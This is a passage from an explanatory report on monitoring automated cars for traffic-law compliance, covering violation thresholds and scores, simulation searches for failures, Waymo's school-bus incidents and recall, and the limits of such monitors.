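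Precise articles, such as a minimum following distance of 50 metres, could be used as written. Vague ones needed thresholds, which Yu and colleagues took from the recordings. In 99.04 percent of lane changes, the car spent no more than 6 seconds on the line, so the monitor counts a longer time as a violation. For the rule that a lane change must not "impede" others, they looked for cases where the car behind in the new lane braked noticeably or left its usual position. They then fitted a minimum gap between that car and the one changing lanes. The gap is 13.6 metres at equal speeds and 30.6 metres if the car behind is 5 metres per second faster.

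The highway recordings contain 53,761 trajectories, and those from four city intersections contain 30,953. The table gives the main results.

| Rule | Cases in which it applied | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Highway speed limits | 18,953 | 95.06% |
| Following distance of 50 m | 18,261 | 84.46% |
| At most 6 s on a lane line | 4,181 | 4.04% |
| Lane change without impeding others | 3,729 | 19.25% |
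| No entry on a red light | 12,994 | 4.19% |
| Left turn gives way to oncoming traffic | 5,467 | 1.85% |

The roads were congested, so the first two figures don't mean that nearly all of these drivers were dangerous. The left lane had a minimum speed of 100 kilometres per hour, and one car that the monitor flagged was travelling at 55.5 kilometres per hour, 19.7 metres behind the car ahead. The monitor applied the text of the law correctly, but hardly anybody could comply in such heavy traffic. If a formula for an automated car included these rules without an exception for congestion, the car would have no lawful way to drive in heavy traffic.

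The lane-change figure has a different weakness. Yu and colleagues set the minimum gap using 767 lane changes, 33 of which clearly interfered with the car behind. At the threshold they chose, the monitor produced 160 false alarms and missed 8 violations. If those 33 cases are the violations it was meant to find, it caught 25, and more than six out of seven alarms were false. The left-turn threshold instead produced 9 false alarms and 42 misses. A company that uses the monitor to give its software early warnings may accept many false alarms, but a regulator that uses it to impose fines can't.

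Yu and colleagues also installed the monitor in an automated truck and staged three violations on a test road. The monitor detected all three and took about 1.3 milliseconds per evaluation, fast enough for continuous use. It checks only what the truck has already done. The truck began to drive on a lane line at 30 seconds, and the monitor reported the violation at 36 seconds, as the rule requires. Preventing the violation would have required predicting where the truck was going.

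### Measuring how badly a drive breaks a rule

Pass or fail is too coarse for comparing two unlawful drives. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, therefore give each rule three violation scores between 0 and 1, where 0 means that the drive satisfies the rule:

- The *instantaneous* score measures the violation at one moment with respect to one road user or object.
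- The *instance* score combines the instantaneous scores over the whole drive.
- The *total* score combines the instance scores of all the road users or objects to which the rule applies.

Suppose the instantaneous score is the missing distance divided by the required 2 metres. In drive 2, it is 0 for the first three samples, 0.15 at 1.5 seconds and 0.4 at 2.0 seconds. The engineer chooses how to combine these values. The maximum gives an instance score of 0.4, and the average over the five samples gives 0.11. If the car then stays where it is for another ten seconds, the maximum remains 0.4 while the average rises towards 0.4. The maximum suits a rule about collisions, where one bad moment is enough to cause harm, and an average or a sum over time suits a rule about blocking a lane.

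Xiao and colleagues also propose a pass/fail test for situations where no drive can keep every rule. The test rejects a drive if a controller can be found that breaks the rules less, given their order of priority. In the earlier example of a pedestrian who steps out 6 metres ahead, a car that can't swerve and brakes as hard as possible stops 1 metre from the pedestrian. It violates the 2-metre rule but passes the test, because no drive could have done better. A car that brakes at 9 metres per second squared instead of 10 stops 0.4 metres away, and the test rejects it.

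This is a fairer standard than the plain formula, but it depends on how well the search finds better drives. It also uses hindsight, because the offline version knows the movements of all road users from the start. A car might fail the test for not avoiding a pedestrian its sensors could not yet detect. Xiao and colleagues' online controller uses only information within its sensing range, so comparing a drive with that controller's result would distinguish bad decisions from failures the car could not have foreseen.

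### Searching simulations for failures

Recorded drives contain few dangerous situations, and engineers can't safely stage many on real roads. In a simulator, a program can search for situations in which the car breaks a rule. The program changes details of the scenario, such as when a pedestrian steps out, and uses the margin to choose the next change.

For example, a simulated car travels at 10 metres per second, takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It needs about 13.3 metres to stop.

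| Pedestrian steps out at | Car stops short by | Margin on the 2-metre rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 6.7 m | 4.7 m |
| 18 m | 4.7 m | 2.7 m |
| 16 m | 2.7 m | 0.7 m |
| 15 m | 1.7 m | −0.3 m |

A pass/fail check would give the same result for the first three scenarios, with no hint about where to look next. The search can instead follow the falling margin to the failure at 15 metres. In simulated scenarios, Chang and colleagues use a rulebook error, which is the sum of the weights of all violated rules. This error can also score a search, but it changes only when the car breaks another rule or stops breaking one.

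The search can easily produce useless failures. If the pedestrian steps out 8 metres ahead, the car can't stop in time however hard it brakes. At 15 metres, braking at 10 metres per second squared would have stopped the car with 5 metres to spare, so that failure was avoidable and worth correcting. Xiao and colleagues' test could automatically separate avoidable failures from unavoidable ones.

For a personalized car, the search should vary the weights too. Some passengers' weights produce smaller gaps, which leave less room for error, so testing a single set of weights may miss the worst case. A search that finds no failure doesn't prove that none exists, since it may not have tried a combination that causes one.

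### Driverless cars and stopped school buses

US investigations of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, show that a car can break a definite rule even after its developer has tested a correction. Drivers must stop and remain stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. In signal temporal logic, the rule could take the same form as the pedestrian rule: whenever the stop arm is out and the car has not passed the bus, the car must stay short of the bus until the arm is in.

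NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on September 22, 2025. A Waymo car with no safety operator approached a stopped school bus from a side street. It stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

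A formula that requires only a stop, like the 2024 intersection formula, could accept this drive. The definition of "stop arm out" also matters. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) covers passing a bus that is just finishing loading passengers or is preparing to load them, for instance by beginning to extend its stop arm. A predicate that becomes true only when the arm is fully extended would miss a bus that has just begun to extend it.

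In the recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that its software has features to keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car was waiting for a bus, the software could wrongly classify the car as an obstruction and drive on. The features already existed, but this behaviour appeared only after an August 2025 release changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. Tests of the older version therefore gave no assurance about the new one. The software also wrongly ranked avoiding an obstruction above the duty to remain stopped. If the school-bus law had ranked strictly higher, the car would have stayed stopped despite the wrong prediction.

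Waymo validated a correction, installed it in all affected cars between November 5 and 17, 2025, and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA opened a query a year later into whether the correction was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified occurred after Waymo said the update was complete. The query covers 2,895 vehicles and is not a finding of a defect.

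The timing doesn't prove that the correction had no effect. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the update, while NHTSA's investigation continued for almost a year after it. Comparing the two periods requires knowing how many stopped school buses the cars met in each. NHTSA asked Waymo for this number, along with Waymo's test results and its methods for monitoring whether the cars obey school bus signals.

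A later incident had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. If the car's log stored that answer as a fact, a monitor using the log would treat the rule as never having applied, even though video evidence showed that it did.

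Five other vehicles passed the same bus. A threshold based on what most drivers do would have allowed this behaviour, so Yu and colleagues' approach should be used only for rules that the law leaves vague.

Records from outside Waymo were important throughout the investigation. Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to Waymo about a letter that had listed 19 incidents in Austin and asked the company to stop driving while students were being picked up or dropped off. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). But a violation leads to a citation only if somebody notices and reports it. Waymo found the first event in its recall notice through its own monitoring, and that event did not lead to a citation.

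### How a check can mislead

A monitor that relies on the car's data is affected by the car's errors. Yu and colleagues' monitor relies on the truck's data when it runs on board, but their traffic recordings were made from the air and gave it an unusually complete view. If the car measures distances to within 0.3 metres, a measured margin of 0.2 metres should count as undecided. If the sensors miss an object, the monitor has no distance to check and can't report a violation involving that object. Manas and colleagues describe a system that retrieves the law on school buses and has a language model advise the car to stop, but it would not help if the car failed to recognize the flashing lights. Independent sensors, such as cameras on the bus or beside the road, can expose these errors.

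The monitor may also lack the relevant rule or fail to apply it. This can happen when someone writes the formula incorrectly or doesn't match the law to the situation. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models match 310 provisions of Chinese traffic law to the types of scenario they apply to.

| Method | Applicable scenario labels found | Assigned labels that were correct |
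|---|---|---|
| Language model without training for the task | 95.6% | 19.3% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 39.0% | 87.3% |
| Jian and colleagues' method | 95.3% | 76.3% |

A monitor based on the first method would apply many irrelevant rules and raise false alarms. One based on the second would often fail to apply the right rule, so its report would contain few violations and look reassuring. Even the best method misses about one label in twenty.

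A recording that ends too early can hide a violation. If the recording of drive 2 stopped at 1.0 seconds, the drive would pass with a margin of 1.2 metres. In Atlanta, a recording that ended while the car was waiting would have shown a lawful stop. Under an "eventually" rule, a car that was about to stop may instead fail because the recording ended too early. The recording should continue until the rule no longer applies. For a school bus, that is when the arm is in or the car has left.

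The worst violation in a drive is hard to identify when the rules use different units, and converting violations to scores between 0 and 1 doesn't solve this because the ranking can depend on how the engineer scales them. Suppose a car comes 0.8 metres too close and exceeds the speed limit by 1 metre per second. If the engineer divides the distance by 2 metres, its score is 0.4. The speed score is 0.2 if they divide by 5 metres per second but 0.5 if they divide by 2, so the choice of divisor changes which violation ranks as worse. It is safer to report each rule's margin in its own units and use a fixed order of priority to decide which violation matters most.

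Tests on familiar scenarios can make a system look better than it is. Yu and colleagues set their thresholds and counted violations on the same recordings, so the error rates may be higher on other roads. If an engineer adjusts a planner until it handles one pedestrian crossing, testing it there again mainly confirms that the adjustment worked. The test set needs different road layouts, speeds and pedestrian movements, chosen before the engineer sees how the planner performs.

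### Evidence for a personalized car

The proof about positive weights is a good start toward justifying the claim that a personalized car keeps the rules, because it covers every passenger at once. Tests are still needed for what the proof leaves out.

| Evidence needed | What the weighted-formula studies supply |
|---|---|
| A formula that matches the law | hand-written rules for single scenarios, some with errors |
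| Lawful plans for any passenger | a proof for the planned time steps, if the planner enforces the formula |
| A limit on how far the car strays from the plan, including between time steps | a simulator pilot with four people, in which the car could not follow the plan exactly |
| Correct perception | no test, since positions and speeds were already known |
| Lawful driving in new scenarios, including ones chosen to cause failures | no broad test; the experiments covered one scenario at a time |
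| A low violation rate on public roads | no road test |

The studies therefore support a claim about rankings and plans, but not yet one about cars on the road.

Estimating a car's violation rate from road driving would require counting encounters as well as violations, and showing that the rate is low would take many encounters. If a car meets 300 stopped school buses and passes none of them unlawfully, its true violation rate could still be as high as 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 encounters without a violation. The encounters must also be independent and typical of those the car will meet.

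Engineers could test whether personalization itself adds risk by running the same car through the same scenarios twice, once with default weights and once with a passenger's. They should include the weights that produce the smallest lawful margins, because tracking and perception errors matter most there. They would have to repeat the tests whenever the software changes, since a change in prediction made Waymo's cars drive past school buses.
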